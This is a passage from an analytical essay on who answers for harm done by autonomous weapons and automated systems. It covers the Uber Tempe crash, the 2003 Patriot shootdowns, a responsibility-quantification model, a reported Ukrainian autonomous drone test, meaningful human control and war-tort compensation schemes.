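The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human in such a system a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest operator absorbs the blame for an accident, even if they had little control over what happened, and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors,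 and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with.

Her argument fits Tempe only in part. Vasquez had real control for several seconds and did not use it, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But the argument explains the outcome of the prosecution well. Only Vasquez was convicted, and no court examined the decisions that had made her the last safeguard.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

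The crews of American Patriot air defence batteries had less control than Vasquez. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both of its crew. The system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired in self-defence.

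A British board of inquiry found several causes. The Patriot's criteria for recognising these missiles were based on types from around the world, not on the threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a friendly plane could meet them. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

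On 2 April another Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. It called for more human involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

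These crews were watching their screens and believed what they saw, which is automation bias in the narrower sense. The official findings were fairer to the crews than Elish's argument would predict, because the findings focused on the classification criteria, equipment and training. Still, a soldier had decided to fire on the Tornado, so the decision was nominally under human control.

*The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022) describes a similar problem with newer technology. It gives the example of a pilot who attacks a convoy because sensor drones have assessed it as a military target, when the vehicles are in fact full of refugees. The pilot makes the decision, but all the information behind it comes from the drones.

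### Measuring the human's contribution

Two Israeli engineers have tried to put a number on how much such a person contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human's share of responsibility for an action as:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally carried out, such as attacking an object or leaving it alone. Y₁ to Yₘ are the measurements that the machine takes, Yₐ is its analysis of them and Yₛ is the action it selects. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

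H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of each possible action. Entropy is 0 if the action is certain and 1 if two actions are equally likely. The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once everything the machine did is known. In the model, only the human can cause this remaining uncertainty. A result of 0 means the machine fully determines the action, and a result of 1 means it has no influence.

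For a weapon that labels each object as a target or not and leaves the decision to an operator, the formula reduces to H(Z | Y) / H(Z), where Y is the label. Suppose the weapon examines 1,000 objects and labels 200 as targets. The operator must approve every attack, never attacks an unlabelled object, and approves 196 of the 200. Knowing the labels then leaves very little uncertainty:

- H(Z | Y) = 0.2 × 0.141 = 0.028, because the operator's choice is in doubt only for the fifth of objects labelled as targets, and even then only slightly.
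- H(Z) = 0.714, because the weapon attacks 19.6 per cent of all objects.
- Resp(Z) = 0.028 / 0.714, or about 4 per cent.

The operator formally made every decision to attack, but the machine's labels account for 96 per cent of the variation in what happened. If the operator had rejected a quarter of the labelled targets, the operator's decisions would have accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation.

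Douer and Meyer also modelled how a perfectly rational operator would behave. If the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, the human's share falls below 20 per cent. It rises again if the two have very different priorities, for example because the operator considers hitting a civilian much worse than the designers did. The model gives the same result whether the operator must approve each attack or can only veto it, but only because it ignores the possibility that the operator has no time to use the veto.

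The same researchers later tested the measure in two laboratory experiments, in which people classified items with the help of automated systems of varying quality. The measure's predictions correlated strongly with how much the participants actually contributed and how responsible they felt. The main exception was that people who were poor at the task relied too little on systems that were much better at it. The results support the measure as a description of behaviour, at least in a laboratory.

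Douer and Meyer's measure is a poor guide to blame, however. A driver who watches television and never intervenes scores zero, because the machine determines everything, yet that is what Vasquez did wrong. An operator who approved labelled targets by tossing a coin would score about 43 per cent, far more than a careful operator who agreed with an accurate machine. The measure also averages over many decisions, whereas a court has to judge one. Douer and Meyer themselves distinguish causal responsibility, which they measure, from the duties that come with a person's role, and blame depends on both.

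### What a control rule should require of makers

If any human with an approval button satisfies a requirement of meaningful human control, the requirement protects manufacturers. A manufacturer can add the button, say the weapon is under human control, and leave the operator to answer for the result. It would also have a reason not to give the operator better information, because a better-informed operator might reject more attacks and make the weapon look less effective.

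A rule that requires effective control has the opposite result. The manufacturer would have to show that ordinary operators can notice an error and stop the attack in time, so its duty would include the display, alarms and warnings. Bo excludes interfaces from a programmer's duties, so the company would have to make someone else responsible for them.

A better alarm would not always be enough. If Uber's car had alerted Vasquez as soon as it recognised the emergency, she would have had 1.2 seconds to react, which is probably too little even for an attentive driver. The car might have slowed down earlier, when its software kept reclassifying what was ahead. A drone whose software switches between "bus" and "troop carrier" could break off its attack instead of leaving an operator two seconds to decide which is correct.

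Operators also need information other than the machine's conclusion. A Patriot crew that sees only a missile symbol can only agree with it or guess. If the display also shows how certain the classification is, where friendly planes are flying, and what else could explain the radar track, the crew has a reason to disagree when something looks wrong. The army would have to supply some of this information, but the manufacturer decides whether the screen can show it.

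The manufacturer should tell the army the weapon's error rates and how long crews took to catch each kind of mistake in tests. A company that advertises a weapon as needing hardly any supervision should not be able to blame the operator for supervising it badly. Operators are still responsible for their own duties before and during an attack.

Douer and Meyer raise a serious difficulty for any rule requiring human control. They expect operators to contribute less and less as machines become better than people at the relevant tasks, until armies keep operators only to satisfy a regulation. They think governments will have to choose between removing the human and limiting the machine. Their argument is persuasive if both do the same job, such as recognising tanks in images, but less so if the human has information the machine lacks, for example that a ceasefire began an hour ago. A control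 rule should therefore require an assessment of what the operator can add, and should not allow a weapon whose operator can add nothing.

Regulators could use the measure in tests to find operators who approve almost everything. They should not set a minimum score, because a manufacturer could meet it by making operators less consistent. It would be more useful to plant known errors in realistic trials and count how many the operators catch in time.

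### Where the comparison with war fails

Uber both made the car's driving system and employed its driver. In war, a company usually makes the weapon and an army employs the operators. The manufacturer would be at fault for software that did not account for jaywalkers, but the army would normally be at fault for removing the second operator and failing to check the videos. A weapons company would therefore be responsible for only some of Uber's failings, unless it also trained the crews or advised on how many operators were needed.

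A self-driving car can also respond to doubt fairly safely by slowing down. An attacking drone can often break off its attack, but a Patriot crew that holds its fire may die if the missile is real. Makers of defensive weapons therefore have a better excuse for giving operators little time to decide, but not for identifying missiles by criteria so broad that a friendly jet meets them.

The law also differs. Arizona could charge Vasquez with negligent homicide, but mere carelessness is not a war crime. Tesla could not claim that the government had approved its design, as an American weapons manufacturer might. A civilian's death also does not show that a weapon failed, as hitting a pedestrian does for a car, because the weapon may have been working as intended in a lawful attack.

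The greatest difference between the two cases may be the evidence. Uber gave investigators the car's data and a playback of what its sensors had recorded, and the investigators returned to the road at night to check what a driver could have seen. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators had only wreckage and the contents of a small computer. Without the car's data, nobody could have known that Uber's car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, and the driver's phone use might have seemed to explain the crash completely.

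## What users must know and do before they launch

Around mid-2024, a Ukrainian military unit reportedly sent ten autonomous quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched a chosen area and attacked what it found. They had no radio link and sent back no video. Pilots later flew other drones over the area to check the results. The targets hit included "a couple of soldiers and one truck", according to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*.

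The story comes from one man, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of the drone company Aero Center, who says he was not there. He told it to *New Scientist*, which published it on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. No published account names the unit, the officer who ordered the launch or the person who chose the area. Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, writes that the company sent the drones that checked the results. If so, its staff took part in the operation as well as supplying it.

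The users knew roughly what the weapon would do. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, meaning everything the drones found in that area. They could not know whom the drones would find, and nobody has described how they checked for civilians or wounded soldiers. They limited the attack by choosing the area, the length of the flight and the number of drones, and the battery limited it further. Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian flight instructor, told Komersant Ukrainian (*Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*) that the mode comes on well beyond friendly positions and that the drone uses nearly all its energy, so it cannot fly back. These limits protected Ukrainian troops but not a Russian soldier in the search area who was trying to surrender.

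Killing enemy soldiers in battle is normally lawful, and there is no evidence that these soldiers were surrendering or wounded. The test may still have violated Ukrainian policy. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the government now prohibits using AI in the final stage of attacks on enemy soldiers, though it is unclear whether it already did so in 2024. Kokhanovskyy says that existing restrictions have kept the project from going further. Euromaidan Press reported that in July 2026 the head of the defence ministry's AI centre said that Ukraine was not building fully autonomous weapons and that a human makes the final decision. But officials have also talked to defence companies about relaxing the rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). *How AI drones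 are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly answer for a machine that learns to behave in ways its makers and users could not predict. Three years later Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons and concluded that deploying autonomous ones is unethical, as *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) recounts. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, starts his summary of the argument with a premise about what ethical warfare requires. In full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

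1. To wage war ethically, people must be able to hold somebody justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. Nobody is justly responsible for an outcome they could neither control nor foresee.
3. Once an autonomous weapon is active, neither its programmer nor its commander can control or foresee whom it will kill.
4. The weapon is not a moral agent, so it makes no sense to hold it responsible.
5. Nobody is therefore justly responsible for the deaths, and using the weapon is unethical.

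Suppose the drones near Bakhmut had killed a Russian medic. If a soldier had shot the medic against orders, Ukraine could have put the soldier on trial. But if the drones had done it, the commander could say he had only chosen an area, and the programmer could say she had only trained a model to find people.

Few philosophers dispute the fourth premise, so most replies concern the others. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander did have control, because nothing would have happened if the commander had not activated the weapon. A commander who can leave ten drones in their boxes does control whether they kill anyone, but making the decisive choice is not enough for blame. Someone who sets off a hidden bomb by turning on a light also makes the decisive choice, but is innocent because they had no way of knowing about the bomb.

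A stronger reply is that a commander who knowingly takes a risk is responsible for taking it. People who fire through a closed door do not know who is behind it, but they know that somebody may be, and nobody would accept their ignorance as an excuse. A commander who releases drones that attack everything they find is in a similar position. The third premise fails to distinguish between not knowing which person will die and not knowing that the wrong person might.

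On this view, the commander's blame depends on how large the risk was and what the commander did to reduce it. If the commander had studied good test results, scouted the area and launched over an apparently empty battlefield, and the medic had wandered in anyway, the commander would deserve little blame. The death might then have no culprit. But the same can happen when a well-made artillery shell lands short, and few people conclude that artillery is unethical. The first premise is therefore too strong if it requires a culprit for every accident.

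Sparrow's defenders could reply that such accidents would be routine in an army with thousands of unpredictable weapons. That is a serious objection to fielding the weapons, but the people who decided to field them knew the risk and can be held responsible for it.

If the developer knew that the model often mistook medics for fighters and didn't disclose it, the developer is to blame for the hidden risk, and the commander has a much better excuse. If neither tested the model on medics, both were probably careless. A true responsibility gap arises only when everyone took reasonable care, which should be rarer than the argument about such gaps suggests.

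Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises. Only the culpability gap, in which nobody is to blame for a harm, concerns blame. Gaps in moral and public accountability mean that nobody can explain why the harm happened, and a gap in active responsibility means that nobody is in a position to prevent it. A commander who took the blame for the medic's death would fill only the culpability gap. Without video, nobody could explain to the medic's family or a court why the drone attacked, and nobody could have called it off during the search.

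### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 Santoni de Sio and another philosopher, Jeroen van den Hoven, proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, which they called tracking and tracing. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) explains that they started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Somebody out for a walk guides their own steps even if they never meet a cliff, because they would stop at the edge of one. A sleepwalker might take the same route without guiding their steps.

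Tracking requires the whole system of people, machines and procedures to respond to the relevant human reasons, so the system must behave differently when there is a good moral reason to do so. This does not require a person to steer each drone. *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, which covers civilian rescue swarms and other crisis technology, gives the example of people controlling the mission's purpose, its boundaries and the classifications that matter morally. Having a human pull the trigger is not enough, because an operator who approves every recommendation, through automation bias or lack of time, does not respond to reasons the machine has missed.

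Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand their own moral role, including that others may rightly blame them for the results.

The drones near Bakhmut responded to some of the commander's reasons. They attacked where the commander wanted enemy soldiers dead and, as far as anyone has reported, nowhere else. But the attack should also have changed if a soldier had dropped his rifle and raised his hands, if a medic had been treating a casualty, or if a ceasefire had begun five minutes after the launch. On Kokhanovskyy's description, it would not have. The system failed the tracking condition even if none of these things happened, because the condition depends on how the system would have responded if they had.

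Careful planning could partly make up for a drone that cannot recognise such reasons. If reconnaissance has shown that an area contains empty trucks and no people, nobody is there whose surrender the drone could miss. This works well for a depot or a ship but badly for a trench, where soldiers can be wounded or surrender anywhere.

In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's framework, the reasons that a system should track can include those of legislators as well as commanders. If Ukraine's ban was already in force, the drones did what the unit wanted even though the government had forbidden it, and an army can hardly claim human control over a weapon that its own government's policy excludes.

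The result for tracing is less clear. Kokhanovskyy evidently understood the general effect of the weapon, but he did not attend the launch. The commander presumably knew the area, but may have known little about the model's errors. If the developer understands only the software and the commander only the battlefield, neither can judge whether the software suits that battlefield, even though their combined knowledge may seem sufficient. Tracing should therefore require that the developer's knowledge reach whoever decides whether to launch. That person must also accept being answerable for the decision, which is hard to establish while the unit remains anonymous.

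### Four demands on users

To meet both conditions, users have to understand the weapon and the place where it will operate, set limits on the attack, stop it where they can, and decline to launch a weapon they cannot control. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), a set of guidelines for Ukraine's forces, turns most of these requirements into instructions. The guidelines came out after the test and are only recommendations, but they give a fair idea of what a careful unit would do.

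Users must first understand the setting. Under the guidelines, they should confirm a target's status from two independent sources where feasible and carry out additional reconnaissance before using an autonomous system. They should keep such systems out of densely populated areas except when imperative military necessity requires their use. The guidelines recommend autonomous drones only where users know how many civilians are present, can keep watching, and can intervene if something changes. The unit on the front line near Bakhmut may have met the first condition, but it had no video and no link, so it could not have met the other two.

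The limits on an attack must match what users know. If the reconnaissance is an hour old when a one-hour search begins, the information may be two hours old by the end. A commander who has checked one tree line should not let the drones search the village behind it. Limits on the types of target matter as much as limits on the area. According to dev.ua, reports from 2023 already described Ukrainian drones that found and attacked vehicles, but not infantry, without human help. A drone restricted to vehicles can still kill people, but it does not target a soldier crawling away from a burning truck.

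So that an attack can be stopped, Geneva Call recommends that a drone switch to a safe mode when it loses contact, for example by returning to base, shutting down or neutralising itself. Svitan describes Terminator mode as software that activates when communication is lost, which would be the opposite. Kokhanovskyy says the mode starts after a set flight, with no link at any point. In either version, losing contact made the drone more dangerous to anyone nearby. An army has an obvious reason to want this, since a safe mode would let the enemy defeat every drone with a jammer. That is a good reason for weapons aimed at a radar or a parked tank, but a much weaker one for weapons that search for people.

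Under the guidelines' checklist, operators may not launch until they have confirmed every point, including that the operator keeps the final decision on engagement. The drones near Bakhmut could not have passed. However, the checklist also allows a launch if a superior commander authorises it. If an operator refuses to launch, someone more senior must give an explicit order, so this exception makes it easier to identify who took the decision, but it does not make the weapon more controllable.

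Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, express similar demands as a score. They designed it for cyber weapons, but its five questions suit a drone as well. They ask how well users understand the system (U) and can predict its targets (P), whether they can override it (O), how much time they have to intervene (T), and whether outsiders can audit the attack afterwards (A). Each answer gets a mark between 0 and 1:

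Score = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

The Bakhmut drones would get 0 for override, because no abort command could reach them, and 0 for time, because nobody could see an attack before it was over. They would also get 0 for audit if no log survived. Even with full marks for understanding and prediction, they would score only 0.5.

The pass mark depends on π, the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian. With the values that Nayak and colleagues use, which they call illustrative, it works out as:

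Pass mark = 0.7π + 0.28

For a target that is certainly civilian, the pass mark is 0.98, and no system they examined reaches it. On an evacuated front line, where π might be 0.1, the pass mark falls to 0.35, and the drones could pass even with no means of stopping them. Nayak and colleagues prevent this by also setting a minimum for each question, which for override is about 0.93. This is a better test because a commander's excellent knowledge of the weapon doesn't help a soldier who surrenders after the launch if no one can stop the attack.

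### Accepting responsibility in advance

In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed that if some unpredictability is unavoidable, a person could agree beforehand to answer for it. They called this a moral gambit. According to *A Moral Bind?* (2023), a reply to them, they would permit the use of an autonomous weapon only if a person accepts responsibility in advance for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. They also propose institutional safeguards. Both developers and commanders can take the gambit, hoping that nothing will go wrong but agreeing that it will count against them morally if it does.

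The proposal answers the objection that it is unfair to blame someone for an unforeseeable death, because that person has freely agreed to bear the blame. It also bars the army from using a weapon if no one who understands it is willing to answer for it.

But soldiers work under orders. A captain whose colonel tells him to sign has not freely accepted responsibility, and an army could end up blaming whoever was least able to refuse. Accepting responsibility also does not make the people at risk any safer. It would not have protected the Russian soldiers near Bakhmut if a Ukrainian officer had promised to feel responsible for them. The gamble can settle who answers for the risk that remains after every reasonable precaution, but it should not replace those precautions.

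In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders sign an "advance control directive" for weapons that are too fast, too slow or too numerous for anyone to supervise, much as patients sign an advance care directive setting out the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Before signing, commanders would work with the system in development, simulations, exercises and trials until they were confident that it could identify lawful targets and that people would be accountable for deploying it. A simulation could slow down a weapon that reacts in milliseconds, so its commander could examine each decision, or speed up a submarine drone on which nothing happens for weeks.

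The comparison with medicine is imperfect because commanders, unlike patients, sign for risks to other people's bodies. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist rather than a lawyer, leaves the legal details for later work and acknowledges that a directive may not explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly. A directive would still be a valuable record. For the Bakhmut test, it would have had to name the officer, the area, the hours, the permitted targets and the evidence that no protected people were there. Investigators could then compare the officer's reasons with what happened, which they cannot do at present.

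A later paper with the same title, *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), proposes replacing the idea of control altogether with command. It argues that developing autonomous systems and then restricting them so that humans stay in control is paradoxical. This is less paradoxical than the paper suggests, because armies want autonomy to keep a drone useful under jamming or to spare pilots, and autonomy still does both when the drone has a boundary, a time limit and a short list of targets.

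### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Under the doctrine of superior responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for war crimes by their subordinates, even crimes they did not order, if they knew or had reason to know of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Some lawyers have suggested treating an autonomous weapon as a subordinate, since the commander can send it to a certain area, restrict its targets, replace it or withdraw it.

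*A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) rejects the idea that an autonomous weapon can be a commander's subordinate. Armies direct, restrict and withdraw all their weapons, including howitzers, without treating them as subordinates. The doctrine of command responsibility requires effective control over people. In the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, the International Criminal Court listed signs of such control, including the power to discipline and promote subordinates. Commanders train soldiers on the assumption that they have common sense and a basic morality, and deter them with the threat of punishment, but neither method works on a drone. Spadaro mentions a study in which Dutch defence ministry staff attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone, but how people perceive a machine does not change its legal status.

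The doctrine also requires a subordinate to have committed a complete crime, including its mental element. A machine has no intent, so it cannot commit such a crime. Treating the drone's human operator as the subordinate does not always solve the problem because, as with accomplice liability, there is no underlying crime if the operator made an honest mistake.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) says that the leading authority is against the tempting argument that a commander who had read the manual "should have known" what the weapon would do. A weapon that acts at machine speed may produce no information that would warn the commander before the harm occurs.

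Superior responsibility still applies between human superiors and their subordinates. A general who learned that the unit near Bakhmut meant to release the drones over an inhabited village, and let it happen, could be liable for the crime of the soldiers who knowingly launched them. Spadaro thinks the doctrine remains useful for defining what superiors must do to prevent war crimes when their forces use these weapons.

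The Asser Institute (2023) gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that targets a bus full of civilians. Marta Bo, who works there, asks when an operator or commander who lets that attack continue has committed a war crime by failing to act. The answer depends on whether international humanitarian law places a duty on that individual and whether they could in fact have stopped the weapon. Users can therefore be liable in this way only if they are able to supervise the weapon, intervene and stop it.

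Nobody could have committed this crime near Bakhmut once the drones were on their way, because nobody could see or stop them. Under this rule, an army can reduce its soldiers' exposure to prosecution by buying drones without an abort command. A prosecutor would have to base the case on the launch, which is an act rather than an omission. Attackers must do what they can to verify their targets, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that launching a drone that will pick its target unseen could breach that duty even if criminal intent is impossible to prove. Bo favours a new treaty obligation to keep autonomous weapons under human control. Giving up the ability to stop an attack could then itself be a breach if users had no good reason for it, and they would gain nothing by doing so.

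### What makers have to supply

Users can meet few of these demands alone. A commander can scout a tree line but cannot tell by looking at a drone how often it mistakes a stretcher party for an assault team. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking onto an armoured vehicle, veering away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. Knowing about this fault would stop a commander from firing the drone at a vehicle parked beside a house, which a commander who had read only the sales brochure might do.

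| What the user has to do | What the maker has to supply |
|---|---|
| Judge whether the weapon suits the target and the area | Test results from similar surroundings, with separate error rates for civilians, medics and people who are wounded or surrendering |
| Anticipate failures | A list of known faults and what triggers them, revised after every software update |
| Limit the attack | Settings for area, duration and target type that the crew can check before launch and the software cannot change |
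| Stop the attack | An abort command, and a safe default if contact is lost |
| Explain the attack afterwards | A record that investigators can recover |
| Decline to launch | A clear statement of the uses for which nobody has tested the weapon |

A record can be recoverable even from a drone that blows itself up. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia read the targeting code from a small computer that had survived the explosion. If the maker leaves out the record, a careful commander won't have the evidence that would clear them.

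Sometimes developers should supply a system with less autonomy. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a Ukrainian developer said his team's system had no automatic firing option because of concerns about friendly fire. "We can enable it," he said, but the team first needed more experience and feedback from ground forces to understand when it would be safe. The same precaution would also protect civilians.

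If the maker supplies too little information, the user is excused only for not knowing what the maker concealed. A commander who received no test results knows they are missing, and can ask for them or not launch the drones. Urgency may excuse some ignorance, for example if a unit is about to be overrun, but it would be hard to plead urgency for a planned test.

If the commander near Bakhmut had signed a statement accepting responsibility for everything the drones did, it would not have relieved the maker of responsibility. A person can accept only the risks they know about, just as a patient's consent to an operation does not cover a danger the surgeon concealed. Two people can also both be fully to blame for the same death, so one person's accepting blame does not reduce the other's. A contract between an army and a company can settle which of them pays, but it cannot bind the victims,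 who never signed it.

Full disclosure greatly improves the maker's position. If the company has reported that the model fails in villages and has built in a boundary, and the commander switches off the boundary and sends the drone into a village, most of the blame belongs to the commander. In American law, the government contractor defence may then also protect the company. But a warning does not excuse the company morally if no user could limit or stop the weapon in the role for which it is sold. Even a conscientious commander could then only refuse to launch it, and the company has sold it expecting someone to launch it.

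Small Wars Journal reported in June 2026 that Kokhanovskyy believes Ukraine's rules should change and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a human only for the last step. If the battery attacks only other drones, its crew will not have to worry about missing a surrender. They will still need to know from its maker what it does when a friendly aircraft flies past.

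## Compensation from the state without proof of fault

Crootof argues that a state that fields an autonomous weapon should compensate the weapon's victims even if they can't show that anyone was at fault. In Crootof's example, a weapon armed with torpedoes patrols a stretch of sea, attacking whatever it identifies as an enemy warship, and sinks a cruise ship. If nobody intended this or acted recklessly, nobody has committed a war crime, and the passengers' families may be unable to show that anyone was even careless.

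Crootof calls such an event a war tort. A tort is a civil wrong, such as causing a car accident, for which the wrongdoer owes the victim compensation. Much of modern accident law developed after the machines of the Industrial Revolution began accidentally injuring strangers, and Crootof thinks autonomous weapons create a similar need for new law. Criminal law tries to stop an activity altogether, whereas tort law lets a useful but dangerous activity continue but requires compensation for the harm it causes. She thinks autonomous weapons belong under tort law, partly because they may one day prove more humane than soldiers.

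She rejects the alternative of making negligence a war crime because lethal accidents are so common in war that almost every commander would become a criminal. Prosecutors would then either bring no cases or seem to choose them for political reasons.

### What a victim would have to show

Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a claimant must show that some conduct breached an international obligation and was attributable to the state. Attribution is simple if an army fields the weapon. Crootof argues that the state is then responsible for what the weapon does, whether lawyers compare it to a rifle or to a soldier. Attribution is more complicated if a militia launches the weapon.

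Proving a breach is often harder, because international humanitarian law allows some civilian deaths and excuses reasonable mistakes. If the navy had tested its torpedo weapon well and kept it away from shipping lanes, it might have broken no rule by sinking the cruise ship, in which case the state would owe nothing.

Even after a clear breach, compensation may not reach the victims. Crootof (2022), in *The Case for War Torts*, explains that the claim belongs to the victims' state, which may not want to bring it, may waive it in a peace treaty, or may spend the proceeds on general reconstruction. Criminal trials seldom help either. When she wrote, the International Criminal Court had ordered reparations in three cases, and only one involved individual payments meant to compensate people for their losses. The convicted man in that case could not afford them, so a trust fund financed largely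 by voluntary contributions had to pay. Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, likewise find that civilians often go unpaid even when a state has acted unlawfully.

Crootof has proposed two versions of the remedy. In 2016 she defined a war tort as a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which a state is responsible. She wanted strict liability for autonomous weapons, so that the victim would not have to prove carelessness. The state could defend itself by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

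Under this version, victims may still have to prove something close to carelessness. They must prove a violation, and an army often violates the rules on attacks only if it acted unreasonably, for example by failing to take feasible precautions. Crootof's later article *War Torts* (2022) avoids this problem by proposing that states pay for lawful as well as unlawful acts that harm civilians.

| | Who answers | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Who receives any money |
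|---|---|---|---|
| War crime | An individual | A serious violation, committed intentionally or, in some courts, recklessly | Rarely the victim |
| Ordinary state responsibility | The state | A breach of international law attributable to the state | Usually the victim's state |
| War tort, 2016 version | The state that fielded the weapon | A serious violation by an autonomous weapon, and the resulting injury | The victim |
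| War tort, 2022 version | The state | Harm to a civilian from the state's act in an armed conflict, lawful or not | The victim |

Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, discusses the remaining choices, such as how serious the harm must be, how to prove causation and which defences to allow. Claims could go to a court, a claims commission or a mixture of the two. The American fund for victims of the 11 September attacks is one of her models. She suggests letting people choose between a quick, fairly certain payment and a lawsuit that might establish what happened.

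The families of the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia may have another route to compensation. In November 2022 the UN General Assembly resolved that Russia must make reparation for the injuries caused by its unlawful acts in Ukraine, and in December 2025 a group of states signed a convention to set up a claims commission. Because the invasion was unlawful, the families should not have to prove that the drone or its software broke any further rule. But the family of a civilian killed by a stray Ukrainian drone would have no such claim. Crootof objects to one-off commissions because they leave out victims who attract less political sympathy.

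### The satellite that fell on Canada

States accepted liability without fault in the 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects, which makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. If two satellites collide in orbit, liability depends on fault. The difference makes sense because people on the ground take no part in spaceflight and can do nothing to protect themselves. The convention also covers private launches, so a government may have to pay for damage caused by a company's rocket.

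On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. The debris injured nobody, but Canadian and American teams spent months finding and removing it. Canada put its costs at nearly C$14 million. It claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out expenses it would have had anyway, such as regular salaries. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed, without admitting liability, to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and just over a fifth of the total cost.

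Canada did not have to prove that a Soviet engineer had designed the reactor badly, which it could hardly have proved without Soviet documents. A family suing over a secret targeting model would have the same difficulty proving fault, and strict liability would remove the need to do so. The case also shows the limits of this approach. The two governments disagreed about whether clean-up costs counted as damage under the convention, and they negotiated a settlement without a ruling. Only states can claim under the convention, so an injured person would have had to rely on the Canadian government to take up the case.

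Strict liability is also harder to apply to weapons than to satellites. Damage on the ground from a satellite is plainly an accident, but armies fire weapons to cause damage, and some of the harm to civilians is lawful. A government might accept strict liability for a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle but refuse to compensate every civilian harmed near a legitimate target.

### Recovering the money from the manufacturer

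In a footnote, Crootof describes the state as a stand-in for the people who designed, manufactured, programmed and deployed the weapon. This helps victims, who can claim from one wealthy defendant without working out whose mistake killed their relatives. But a careless manufacturer then pays nothing unless the state pursues it.

Space law offers two models. Britain's Outer Space Act 1986 requires satellite operators to repay the government for claims against it, now usually up to a limit. In the United States, launch companies must buy insurance that also protects their suppliers, and the government may cover some claims above the insured amount. The maker of a faulty valve could therefore pay nothing.

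An army that wanted its money back would start with the purchase contract. The manufacturer might have warranted, for example, that the drone breaks off its attack at the edge of a set area. The defence that protects American contractors from victims' lawsuits would not stop the government from enforcing this warranty. But under the standard American contract terms, once the government has accepted a product, it generally cannot make a claim for defects unless they were hidden or the contract provides otherwise. If an ordinary acceptance test would have revealed that a drone tends to attack buses, the government may have lost its claim by not running one.

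An indemnity clause would be more useful because it can refer directly to payments to victims. The parties should put it in writing, since courts are reluctant to infer one. In *Hercules Incorporated v. The United States*, two makers of Agent Orange, the defoliant that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, tried to recover from the government what they had spent settling claims by people exposed to it. The federal appeals court ruled against them, and in 1996 the Supreme Court agreed that the government had made no implied promise to reimburse them. Courts could be similarly reluctant to infer a company's promise to reimburse a state.

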